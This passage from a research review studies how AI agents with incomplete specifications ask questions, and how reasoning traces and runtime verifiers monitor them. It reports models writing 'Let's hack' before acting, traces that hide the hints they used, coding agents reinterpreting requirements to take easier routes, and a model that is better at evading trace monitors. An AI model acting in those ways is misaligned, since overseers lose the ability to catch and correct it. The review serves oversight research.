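Success on the complete tasks was 76.5%, so most of the loss from missing information remains in every row. The estimate is also generous, because it assumes that one reply supplies everything the task left out.

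Agents asked most often when the goal was missing, presumably because they couldn't proceed without it. A missing constraint doesn't stop the work, and they asked about it in fewer than one run in twenty. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on agents to ask, since an agent that sees no sign of a rule has no reason to ask about it. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

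The airline therefore shouldn't let the agent decide whether to ask before taking actions that are hard to undo. A runtime monitor can require the passenger's confirmation before every cancellation, even when the agent hasn't noticed anything unclear.

### Permission, and disagreement about it

An agent can know every fact about an action and still need permission for it. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) distinguishes asking for a missing fact ("Which of the two reports do you mean?") from asking for permission ("May I permanently delete this file?"). The benchmark has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. A model must choose whether to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse.

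Most of the scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. The agent can move a thumbnail to the trash, where the user has 30 days to restore it, or delete it permanently. Other pairs vary the stakes, who will see the result, or whether the user asked for the action.

Three computer-science students labelled every scenario independently. They all agreed on 79, split two to one on 70 and gave three different answers on 7. Pochampally also measured how often each annotator matched the other two when those two agreed, and found rates of 73.8% to 79.8%. These rates overstate the annotators' consistency because they exclude scenarios on which the other two disagreed.

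The annotators' disagreement was most informative for actions that went beyond the request. For example, a user says "review my calendar for conflicts tomorrow and tell me what you find", and the agent proposes to move a meeting to resolve a conflict. In pairs of this kind, 81% of the annotators' votes were for acting when the user had requested the action, and 53% when the user had not. The ten models' rates of acting fell much more, by 78 to 100 percentage points. Some people evidently want an assistant to fix the conflict, while others want it to report the conflict and wait.

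Not all of the disagreement reflects real differences in preference. In three of the twelve scenarios that plainly omitted a fact the agent needed, most annotators chose to act anyway, whereas all ten models requested the fact every time. Those three labels look like mistakes. But careful annotators could still disagree about the calendar, so some missing conditions have no single answer that is correct for everybody. A majority vote would impose one rule on people who want the opposite. It is better to let each user choose, and to store the choice as a condition for that user's tasks.

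A stored choice applies only to decisions the user is entitled to make. For example, the passenger can give up her own seat but can't authorise a refund that the airline's policy forbids.

Disagreement between annotators also makes agreement scores hard to interpret. Pochampally wrote a simple keyword rule after seeing the scenarios, and it matched the majority label more often than eight of the ten models. Yet the rule gave different decisions within only 9 of the 48 pairs, so it mostly failed to detect the differences the pairs were designed to test.

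The models' stated judgements were a poor guide to how often they asked in practice. When Pochampally gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, all ten asked less often than they had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fell from 47.5% to 4.2%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 32.5% to 20.0%. The two settings differ in several ways, including whether the model sees a proposed action and whether the prompt mentions permission, so the cause is unclear. When given explicit rules about when to ask, three of the models followed them with balanced accuracy between 97.3% and 100%. If the airline knows when it wants its agent to ask, it should therefore say so in the agent's instructions and test the agent with real tool calls.

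The wording of a question also matters. In a follow-up, Pochampally answered 227 of the models' questions with "Yes, go ahead with that action." Of the 120 simple requests for permission, 117 led to the action. The other questions offered alternatives, asked about timing or mixed permission with a request for facts, and a plain yes often failed to settle them. If an agent asks the passenger "Shall I cancel A, or would you rather keep it?" and she replies "yes", her answer doesn't show which she wants. A better question would be "Cancelling A loses your paid seat and your flight home, but cancelling B loses neither. Which should I cancel?" To ask this, the agent must first check what each cancellation would do.

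### Approving a plan before it runs

The passenger can also review a whole plan before the agent acts, when a mistake does the least harm. But she needs to see more than a list of actions. "Cancel A, refund A" looks harmless if she doesn't know that the airline's system will also cancel her flight home.

*VeriPlan* (2025) describes a tool that helps a person check a language model's plan. The tool's translator turns the person's requirements into formal rules about time and order, a model checker tests the plan against those rules, and an adjuster lets the person decide how strictly each rule applies. The tool can look for conflicts that a tired reader might miss, such as overlapping appointments.

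The tool's user study had 12 participants, enough to find out where an interface confuses people but too few to estimate how often they would approve a bad plan. Even if all 12 had rejected the same bad plan, the 95% upper bound on the share of people who would approve it would be 22%.

### Checking the evidence afterwards

Some tasks are easier to review once they are finished. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) studied how people check the answers of agents that search the web. In 96 run records, the agents took about 12 steps on average, but only three were needed to trace the answer. HANSEL uses a language model to find the relevant pages, restores them with the filters and search terms the agent used, and highlights the evidence. In one task, an agent had to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but searched Highland Park instead. A user who spots this can change the location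 on the restored page without repeating the rest of the search.

Fourteen participants each checked eight answers, four with HANSEL and four with an ordinary interface that showed the agent's response and links to its sources. Both interfaces also showed the agent's steps. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had five minutes per task to submit the correct answer.

| | Ordinary interface | HANSEL |
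|---|---|---|
| Average time on correctly completed tasks | 167.7 s | 130.4 s |
| Correct submissions when the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| Correct submissions when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

HANSEL clearly saved time. Overall accuracy was 82.1% with it and 75.0% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Each of the two percentages for wrong answers comes from only 28 attempts, so they differ by only two attempts.

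With either interface, when the agent was wrong, participants failed to submit the right answer about a third of the time or more. They may have noticed some of those errors without managing to correct them. But they had reason to check carefully, because a researcher was present and had asked for correct answers. People checking an agent's work alone at home would probably do worse.

The rise in confidence is a concern because accuracy did not clearly improve. Some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether it had taken them correctly. The selection of pages can also mislead people, since HANSEL found only 86% of those the researchers considered necessary.

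Showing the user evidence afterwards works for an apartment search, because the user can search again. It is less useful for a cancelled flight, because the seat may already have gone to someone else. The airline should therefore ask the user before cancelling, and could leave details such as the wording of the confirmation email for later review.

### Recording choices the request left open

An agent that doesn't ask still makes a choice, and usually nothing in its output shows where. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) studies this in short programs. For example, a request for a function that computes a sphere's volume from its radius leaves open what should happen if the radius is negative. The model picks a behaviour, and the tests may never reveal which. Three models wrote 600 test suites for requests like this, and 42.7% of the suites contained no test that could distinguish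 the two readings Mitsui had in mind.

Running the model again may not reveal that it has chosen one reading of an incomplete request. Mitsui cites work by Richter and Papadakis showing that models often settle on one reading and keep to it, so repeated attempts agree. Questions based on differences between attempts can then miss the ambiguity that matters.

Mitsui's alternative is a record called a decision pin, made before the real program exists:

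1. A model lists by name the points that the request leaves open.
2. For each point, it writes two throwaway programs that are meant to differ only there.
3. The system runs both and keeps a test input only if their results differ.
4. The person chooses between the two results.

The record contains the point the specification left open, the input and the chosen result. Developers can give it to the model as an instruction and later run it as a test.

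For the airline, a pin could settle what the agent does after a timeout. The test case would be a refund that went through even though the payment system's reply was lost.

| | Resend the request | Check first, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds in the test case | Two | One |
| Airline's choice | | ✓ |

The airline can make this choice once for all passengers. The choice to "keep the booking with the paid seat" should be recorded only for the request it came from, because another passenger may prefer the flexible fare.

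Two models each worked on 40 small programming tasks with one point deliberately left open, and produced a pin that captured the intended choice for 85% and 90% of the tasks. Used as tests on 703 separately generated programs, the pins agreed with the benchmark's own classification 96–97% of the time. Programs written with a pin as an instruction gave the chosen result on the pinned input in all 210 cases. But the pins were no better as instructions than ordinary prose that stated exactly when the rule applied, so their main advantage is that a program can check them. Mitsui evaluated the pins, not how well people choose between the results. Agents would be harder to pin than short functions because developers would need a simulator that can reproduce each situation.

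### Fatigue, careless approval and changes of mind

The most common objection to relying on people is that they get tired of questions. When Mitsui had a model review 10 requests three times each, it found the planted open point every time but listed a median of seven points per review. At $5 a question, asking about all seven would cost $35. That is less than the $60 expected loss from cancelling the wrong booking, but far more than the $3 expected loss when the airline can easily undo the mistake. An agent should therefore rank its questions by expected loss and ask only those worth their cost. It can often avoid asking by looking up a fact or choosing an action that is easy to reverse.

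Tired people also approve things without reading them, which makes each question less valuable. If asking reduces the probability of an error from p₀ to p₁, it is worth the cost only when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > c.

In the airline's case, a question that reduces the error rate from 0.30 to 0.10 is worth $40. If most passengers click "approve" without reading and the rate falls only to 0.28, the question is worth $4, less than the $5 it costs. The record of their consent would also make the run look better verified than it was.

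Asking the passenger to choose between two described outcomes should help, because she can't just answer "yes". She could still pick the first option without reading, but the airline can check for this by varying the order. If passengers choose the first booking much more often than the second, many of them are not reading the question. This check can't show whether a particular passenger paid attention.

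A harder objection is that people often don't know what they want until they see it. The passenger may say that the seat doesn't matter, then regret it when she sees that only middle seats are left. An abstract question won't help her much, so before the airline changes anything, it should show her the bookings, seat and refund she would have if it cancelled A, and those she would have if it cancelled B. Decision pins use the same idea for programs. Where nobody can preview the result, a trial period or a free reversal within a day is more useful than another question. If neither is possible, she will have to decide with what she knows, and her answer will be good evidence that she agreed but weaker evidence that she will be happy with the result.

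## Does the written reasoning show why the agent acted?

Suppose a passenger has two bookings, A and B, and hasn't said which one she wants to keep. The airline's agent writes in its trace, "A has a paid seat and B doesn't, so B must be the duplicate", and cancels B. A developer can read that sentence as an argument that B is the duplicate, or as testimony about why the agent cancelled it.

The agent's sentence about the seat can be read as an argument for cancelling B or as testimony about why the agent cancelled B. The argument is weak, whatever caused the cancellation, because the passenger may prefer B's flexible fare. The testimony can be false even if the facts about the seats are right, because the seat may not be what made the agent choose B.

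A proof is valid if its argument holds, even if the model guessed the answer before writing it. The same goes for an agent's calculation of a refund. But whether the written reasoning gives the real cause of an action matters to anyone who wants to judge the agent's intent or predict its next run. If the agent really chose whether to cancel A or B based on the passenger's paid seat, it should cancel A when that seat is on B, but an agent that goes by list order might not.

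Many researchers ask only for monitorability, which is a weaker requirement than a truthful account of why the agent acted. Guan and colleagues define it as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that a trace can help a monitor even if it doesn't faithfully explain how the model reached its answer. For example, "The refund timed out, so I'll send it again" can warn a monitor of a double refund, whatever caused the agent to resend it.

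### Why a trace might be good evidence

The best-known case for traces is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. "Chain of thought" is another name for the reasoning trace.

Part of their case rests on how language models work. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which produce each token by passing information through a fixed stack of layers, from first to last. A late layer's result can reach an early layer only as text, which the model reads when it produces the next token. Reasoning that takes more steps than the stack can carry out must therefore pass through the trace. On easier tasks the model doesn't need the text, but it may still tend to write its reasoning down.

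Developers often reward a reasoning model only for its final answer, so training puts less pressure on the model to make its trace look good than to make its answer look good. Korbak and colleagues give examples of models that wrote "Let's hack" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" before taking those actions.

People may not understand the text that a model uses for its reasoning, and the incriminating part may be missing from it. Some harmful actions, such as cancelling the wrong booking, don't need much reasoning, and it is an open question whether the most harmful ones do.

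Later measurements support the claim that traces add information. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested open models that run each token through the same layers several times. Monitors that saw only the models' actions did much worse than monitors that read the traces. In some examples, the trace explicitly linked the choice to a cue that the final answer omitted.

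*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all now test monitors with and without access to the reasoning trace. The companies use different tasks and measures, so their results are hard to compare. OpenAI has said that its trace monitor would probably have caught the agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 if it had been running. That is plausible, but it is a developer's judgement of how its own monitor would have performed.

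### Planting a hint

The main evidence against trusting traces as accounts of why a model acted comes from experiments that plant a known cause and check whether the trace mentions it. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then repeats it with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention the hint.

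Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that when Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 with six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young then repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, several of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace relied openly on the hint. For the five hints that consisted of added text, the results were:

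| Hint | Switches to the hinted answer | Switches acknowledged in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| You gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |

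The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably more faithful.

Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. This doesn't show that traces improved between 2025 and 2026, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge's definition of acknowledgement was broader, and the model may have changed. The judge alone makes a large difference. A classifier that looked for keywords first, and used three model judges for the unclear cases, put the overall rate at 82.6%.

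Some of the traces that don't mention the hint may also come from runs that the hint didn't influence. Young ran each question once per condition, and models can change their answers between identical runs even at temperature zero, so a model could have switched to the hinted option by chance. Chance switches matter most in the last row, where only 11% of the runs produced a switch. They are unlikely to explain the professor's row, which has three times as many switches.

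Mentioning a hint is still much stronger evidence that the agent used it than silence is that it didn't. Suppose an agent uses a hint in half of its runs, mentions doing so in 69.7% of those runs, and wrongly claims to have used it in 2% of the others (an invented figure). A mention then raises the odds that the agent used the hint by a factor of about 35. Silence lowers the probability from 50% to 24%, or only to 40% if the mention rate is 35.5%, as in the last row. An airline that finds "I'll skip the confirmation" in a trace should take it seriously, but the absence of such a sentence is weak evidence of good conduct.

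Young also searched the traces and final answers for words connected with the hint. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. A keyword search is crude, but the gap is large enough to show that someone who reads only the agent's final message will often miss references to the hint that appear in the trace.

### Reasons that don't need writing down

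Defenders of traces can reply that multiple-choice questions are too easy. If a model can answer without a trace, it may choose an answer before writing a justification. These defenders could argue that traces are reliable when the model needs them to do the task.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested that claim in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They counted a trace as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without one. They then varied one fact in the input and measured how often the answer changed.

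The method also works for the paid seat. Suppose the agent cancels B in 80% of runs when A has a paid seat, and in 50% when neither booking has one. Let p₁ and p₀ be these two rates. The share of the cancellations of B in which the seat played a part is at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.80 = 37.5%.

If the traces included every important influence, at least 37.5% of the traces that end in cancelling B would include the seat as a reason. If only 10% do, the monitorability score is 0.10/0.375, or about 0.27 out of 1.

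On a difficult medical diagnosis task, models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families needed the reasoning trace to reach some of their correct answers. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of those answers, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence.

Bürger and colleagues explain this by distinguishing whether the task requires written reasoning from whether a particular influence on the answer does. A model may need the text to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but it can then take the patient's age or sex into account in a single pass through its layers, without writing anything. They contrast this with a 2025 study by Emmons and colleagues, where monitoring worked almost perfectly. In that study, the model very probably had to reason at length about what the monitor was meant to detect.

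This explanation seems to fit the two results, though nobody has yet tested the upper end of the scale directly. It suggests that a trace is more likely to reveal a complicated scheme than a simple bias, because an agent can act on a simple bias, such as preferring the second booking in a list, without writing anything.

There are two reasons for caution. Bürger and colleagues count any influence that shifts the answer rate by more than eight percentage points as a key factor, and some people would call an eight-point shift minor. The method also can't show for certain what influenced a single run. In the airline's case, at least 37.5% of the cancellations depended on the seat, but a developer can't tell whether a particular cancellation did.

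### Training on the final answer alone

Another way to test a trace is to change it and see whether the answer changes. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased the text in an earlier study of Claude models. The effect on the answers varied considerably from task to task.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to reasoning traces when developers reward only the final answer. It measures two properties, which correspond roughly to testimony and argument.

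Causal importance is the extent to which the answer depends on the trace. For a trace of T tokens, they stopped the model after each token k, made it answer at once, and recorded the probability pₖ of the answer it had eventually given. The score is

CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T),

where p_T is the probability after the whole trace and JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If the model would already give the same answer after the first few words, every term is close to zero, so the rest of the trace changed nothing.

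Sufficiency is how well the trace supports an answer by itself. The researchers deleted the answer from the trace and gave the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without. If the second model gave the same answer both times, they counted the trace as sufficient. This test is lenient because a trace can pass with some of its steps missing.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, on 40 reasoning tasks. The causal importance of its reasoning traces fell on 19 tasks, and their sufficiency fell on 17. At the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. On one task, which involved rearranging a matrix, the model became more accurate while its traces shrank to vague plans.

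Yu and colleagues also trained models to answer without writing a trace, to test whether the traces improved accuracy. On tasks where both scores had ended up low, these models did about as well as those trained with traces. On tasks where at least one score was high, training with traces gave an accuracy 18 points higher. So low scores seem to identify text that the model didn't need.

The problem was fairly easy to correct. On eight tasks with scores near zero, the model first trained on 64 worked explanations from a stronger model, then was rewarded for final answers as before. Causal importance ended near 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency near 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Adding either score to the reward also improved the traces without reducing accuracy.

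These were small models solving short puzzles, so the proportions may not apply to large agents. The chess experiment by Kim and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since rewarding only the right move made the written analysis less accurate. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues the opposite, that this kind of training by itself makes reasoning more monitorable. It relies mainly on planted hints, whereas Yu and colleagues cut traces short, and a model could improve on one measure while getting worse on the other.

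A trace can also strongly affect the model's answer without being an accurate account of why the model gave it. In the medical cases, the model couldn't reach the diagnosis without the written reasoning, but that reasoning left out the patient's sex.

### Choosing to miss a requirement

Despite these problems, a trace can reveal things that the result can't. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, studied coding agents that consider an option that meets a requirement but then commit to one that doesn't, for a reason the agents find acceptable. Wang and Zhang call this specification satisficing, after Herbert Simon's word for taking an option that is good enough.

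In one example, the agent had to add a feature to a Python library that converts raw data into structured objects. If some fields fail to convert, a function called "refine" should repair them with new data "while preserving structured fields", meaning the fields that had already converted. The agent first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which was correct. It then turned to merging all the old and new data, which can overwrite good fields. In its trace, it called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable", and reinterpreted the requirement. The finished code failed two of 69 tests.

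Someone who saw only the code would probably conclude that the agent had misunderstood the requirement or made a careless mistake. The trace shows that the agent had found the right solution and then dropped it, which needs a different remedy, such as a reminder that the requirement isn't negotiable.

The agent's argument is easy to reject, because nothing in the task allows the looser reading. It is harder to tell whether that argument was the agent's actual reason for merging. When Wang and Zhang later asked the agent about the choice, it called the requirement ambiguous and added that merging was the "simplest implementation". Convenience may have mattered more than the wording, but we can't tell from the trace.

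To find such choices, Wang and Zhang interrupted the agent just before it wrote code. They asked it to advise the people who maintain the task description on where it had handled a requirement differently. They then asked it to check each choice against the description. Two models sorted the reported reasons into four types. The airline examples below are invented.

| Reason | Airline example | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
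|---|---|---|---|
| The requirement can mean something else | "Her first message counts as confirmation" | 36 | 77 |
| The case won't arise | "Refund requests don't time out" | 22 | 95 |
| A weaker version is good enough | "I'll check one of her other bookings" | 19 | 32 |
| Two requirements conflict | "Asking would break the rule about fast replies" | 13 | 23 |

GPT-5.6-Luna reported satisficing at least once on 61 of 113 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 105. The agents reported these choices when asked, so the figures don't show how often ordinary traces contain such admissions. The reports also didn't predict which tasks an agent was likely to fail. Without the intervention, GPT-5.6-Luna solved 47.1% of the tasks on which it reported satisficing and 40.9% of the others.

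The full intervention raised the success rate from 44.3% to 50.2%, averaged over four runs. The adviser role seems to have been important. In single runs, the rate was 49.6% with the role and 43.4% when the researchers asked the same question directly. Scores varied by about three points between runs, so this comparison is only suggestive. If the difference is real, an agent's account of its own choices depends partly on how the agent is asked, which is another reason to treat such accounts with caution.

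### Newer models

Evidence about one model's traces may not apply to its successor. When GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor.

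According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI also found that Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning. This weakens the argument from necessity, which covers only tasks that a model can't do without it. Google DeepMind has likewise described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, although its traces remain readable.

### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement would disappear if people said which use of the trace they had in mind. The rest is about facts that experiments can establish. Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways in which a trace can be unfaithful, each with its own test:

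| Possible problem | Test |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer, then writes reasons for it | Plant a cue and see whether the trace mentions it |
| Writing gives the model room to compute, but the words don't reflect the computation | Change or remove parts of the trace and see whether performance drops |
| The exact wording carries hidden information | Paraphrase the trace and see whether performance drops |

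The airline could try the second test in a simulator by stopping the agent after "A has a paid seat and B doesn't", swapping the letters, and letting it continue. If it still cancels B, the sentence probably wasn't the cause. If it switches to A, the sentence can affect the choice, but the list order might affect it too. The edit also makes the trace contradict the booking table, which is an unusual situation for the agent. The developers would need many runs with several different edits.

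Predicting behaviour is a better test of what most developers want from testimony. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Another model, the predictor, saw the answer and had to guess how the first model would answer a similar question, in which one or two details had changed. It guessed once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

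NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, the models scored between 11% and 37%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped the predictor less, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's own explanation contains some information about how it decides. Most of the explanations were written for users, but tests with reasoning traces led to the same conclusion.

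However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle was reasonable, but it was poor evidence of why the model had chosen to drive on. Each model answered each question only once, so some of these reversals may be chance. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence of faithfulness.

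Neither kind of test has covered the situation that matters most when a specification is incomplete, where the agent has to guess a missing condition. In the hint experiments and the medical tasks, the researchers knew which influence to look for, and in the satisficing study the requirement was written in the task. Developers could take tasks with a known missing condition, like those in AM-Bench, and run each one with and without that condition. In the runs without it, they could count how often the agent mentions the gap in its trace, and test whether people who read the trace predict the agent's next guess better than people who see only its actions. If the agent usually mentions the gap, the airline can use the traces to decide when to stop it and ask the passenger, but if it rarely does, the airline will have to require her confirmation whatever the agent writes.

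## Do checks hold when an agent is pushed against them?

Suppose the airline requires the passenger's confirmation before every cancellation, and a program blocks the agent when the confirmation is missing. The agent may then ask the passenger for it, give up, or finish the task in another way that no check covers. Researchers disagree about which to expect.

Some expect partial checks to become more effective as rules are added, because each new rule can only narrow the set of runs that pass. Sceptics reply that this reasoning works only if the agent's behaviour stays fixed. An agent that can't take its usual route may take another, which could break a condition that nobody wrote down.

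Suppose an airline uses an agent without a monitor, and 50% of the agent's runs are acceptable, 30% break a written rule and 20% break only an unwritten condition. The airline then adds a monitor that blocks every breach of the written rules.

| What the agent does after a block | Acceptable | Breaks an unwritten condition | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Finishes acceptably as often as in its other runs | 71% | 29% | 0% |
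| Always finds an unwritten violation | 50% | 50% | 0% |

In all three cases the monitor intervenes in 30% of runs and no run breaks a written rule, so we can't tell from these two figures who is right.

An agent can come under pressure from a check during a run, when a monitor blocks an action and the agent tries again, or during training, when developers reward it according to a verifier's verdict. Training changes how the agent behaves in later runs, including unchecked ones.

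### What blocking can guarantee

The case for combining checks is strongest for rules that something must never happen. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on runtime safety, counts a run as safe under such a rule if no initial part of it violates the rule. Blocking an action never adds a violation, so a run that was safe before the block is still safe after it. An airline can therefore enforce many of these rules at once without a block under one rule violating another.

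The guarantee doesn't cover things that must happen. If the monitor lets the agent cancel booking B and then blocks the refund, the run may satisfy every "never" rule, but the passenger is left without her booking or her money.

The monitor also has to recognise a violation. A model judge's false acceptances and false rejections both accumulate over a run. If a judge catches 94% of bad proposals and its errors are independent, an agent that makes three bad proposals gets at least one past it 17% of the time, and an agent that makes ten does so 46% of the time. If the judge also wrongly blocks 2% of good actions, it will interrupt 45% of faultless 30-action runs.

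### The verifier tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured what agents do after a block. They used two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted every task three times under each of three designs, for a total of 2,970 runs:

- the agent acts without a verifier;
- the model plans, proposes an action and then checks the proposal for general errors, such as a missing identity check;
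- the design is the same, but the verifier's instructions also contain the policy rules.

One model played every role within a design. When the verifier rejected an action, the agent received the reason and could try again, with up to three attempts per turn. After a third rejection, the system carried out the last proposal anyway, which happened in only 28 runs.

The method can work. In one airline run, a customer claimed to have booked ten hours earlier and wanted a full refund. The booking record showed that more than 24 hours had passed, so the policy didn't allow one. The agent planned to issue the refund, but the verifier rejected the action. The agent then explained the rule and transferred the customer to a human.

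Such successes were rare. A separate script audited every run for actions taken before an identity check, transactions without explicit confirmation, and invented or untraceable identifiers. A run counted as a safe success only if it reached the right final state without any of these violations.

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed safely, general verifier | Completed safely, verifier with policy |
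|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

In the best-known result, Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but the safe success rate stayed below 5% in all but one setting. Running the agent with the verifier took 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, an overhead they call the "verifier tax".

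The table doesn't show that blocking caused the agents' low success rates. Without a verifier, the safe success rate was only 0% to 2.6%, and adding one never lowered it. Among runs with a verifier, 18.7% succeeded when it rejected something but no tool returned an error, compared with 21.3% when neither happened. These last two figures include unsafe successes, but they suggest that the agents were struggling before anything blocked them.

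The 94% is also hard to reconcile with the audit. It comes from GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, where 93.7% of all runs contained an invented or untraceable identifier. A third of the runs had no verifier, but even if all of those had this fault, at least 90% of the runs with a verifier had it too. The verifier probably caught the violations it was checking for and missed the bad identifiers. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier reading only text struggles to tell where an identifier came from.

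This is partly what the sceptics predict, because the agents satisfied the verifier and failed on something it didn't detect. But by the same arithmetic, at least 81% of the runs without a verifier had the fault too, so the blocks didn't cause it.

The audit may also have been too strict, because its definition covers identifiers not found in the data the agent retrieved, which could include a genuine order number that the customer typed. The researchers also checked the audit with GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two models under test. In their review of 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues found no independent replication of the result and rated its certainty Very Low.

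### Replacing a forbidden action

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which tries to replace a forbidden action with a permitted one before anything runs. Developers write rules such as "before retrieving an order, the agent must have identified the customer who owns it". Agent-C translates the rules and the log of tool calls into logic. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, then tests whether the agent could still follow the rules after making the proposed call. Agent-C can also query the database, for example to check whether a refund would go to the original payment method.

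Constrained generation supplies the replacement. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible next tokens, so software that controls the choice can rule some of them out. With an open-weight model, Agent-C works as follows:

1. The model writes the name of a tool and then its arguments, and the system checks their format.
2. The solver tests the complete call against the rules and the log.
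3. If the call breaks a rule, the system discards it back to the tool's name and makes the same choice less likely.
4. The model writes another call, until one passes or the attempts run out.

If no call passes, the system takes no action and returns the reason to the model. Closed-model providers don't expose all the probabilities, so with those models Agent-C discards a failing call entirely and prompts the model again. The tests of GPT-5 used this method.

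Kamath and colleagues report that GPT-5's rule conformance rose from 83.7% to 100% with Agent-C, and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. They count a task as a success only if the agent also followed the rules. The 83.7% combines τ-bench's ordinary tasks with 34 in which a customer tries to obtain something forbidden. On the ordinary tasks alone, conformance without Agent-C was 91.9% for retail and 71.3% for airline tasks.

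The combined success figures don't match the separate results. Success rose from 71.0% to 73.6% in retail and from 38.0% to 42.8% in the airline, which gives 61.0% and 64.3% when weighted by the number of tasks. Either way the gain for GPT-5 is a few points. It was much larger for a weaker model, Qwen3-32B:

| Guardrail | Retail: followed the rules | Retail: safe success | Airline: followed the rules | Airline: safe success |
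|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard, a model judge | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

As with Soteria, the perfect conformance follows from the design. The safe success rates are better evidence, since τ-bench checks the final database separately.

### Why the two results differ

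Only a small part of the difference comes from Agent-C giving the agent a way to continue where the other verifier only rejects calls. Kamath and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B with the version of Agent-C that rejects a whole call and prompts again. The model's safe success rate in retail was 11.3% with no guardrail, 36.5% with this version and 42.1% with constrained generation, so most of the gain came without any control over individual tokens. AgentSpec, which only rejected forbidden calls in this experiment, also raised Qwen3-32B's safe success rate in both domains.

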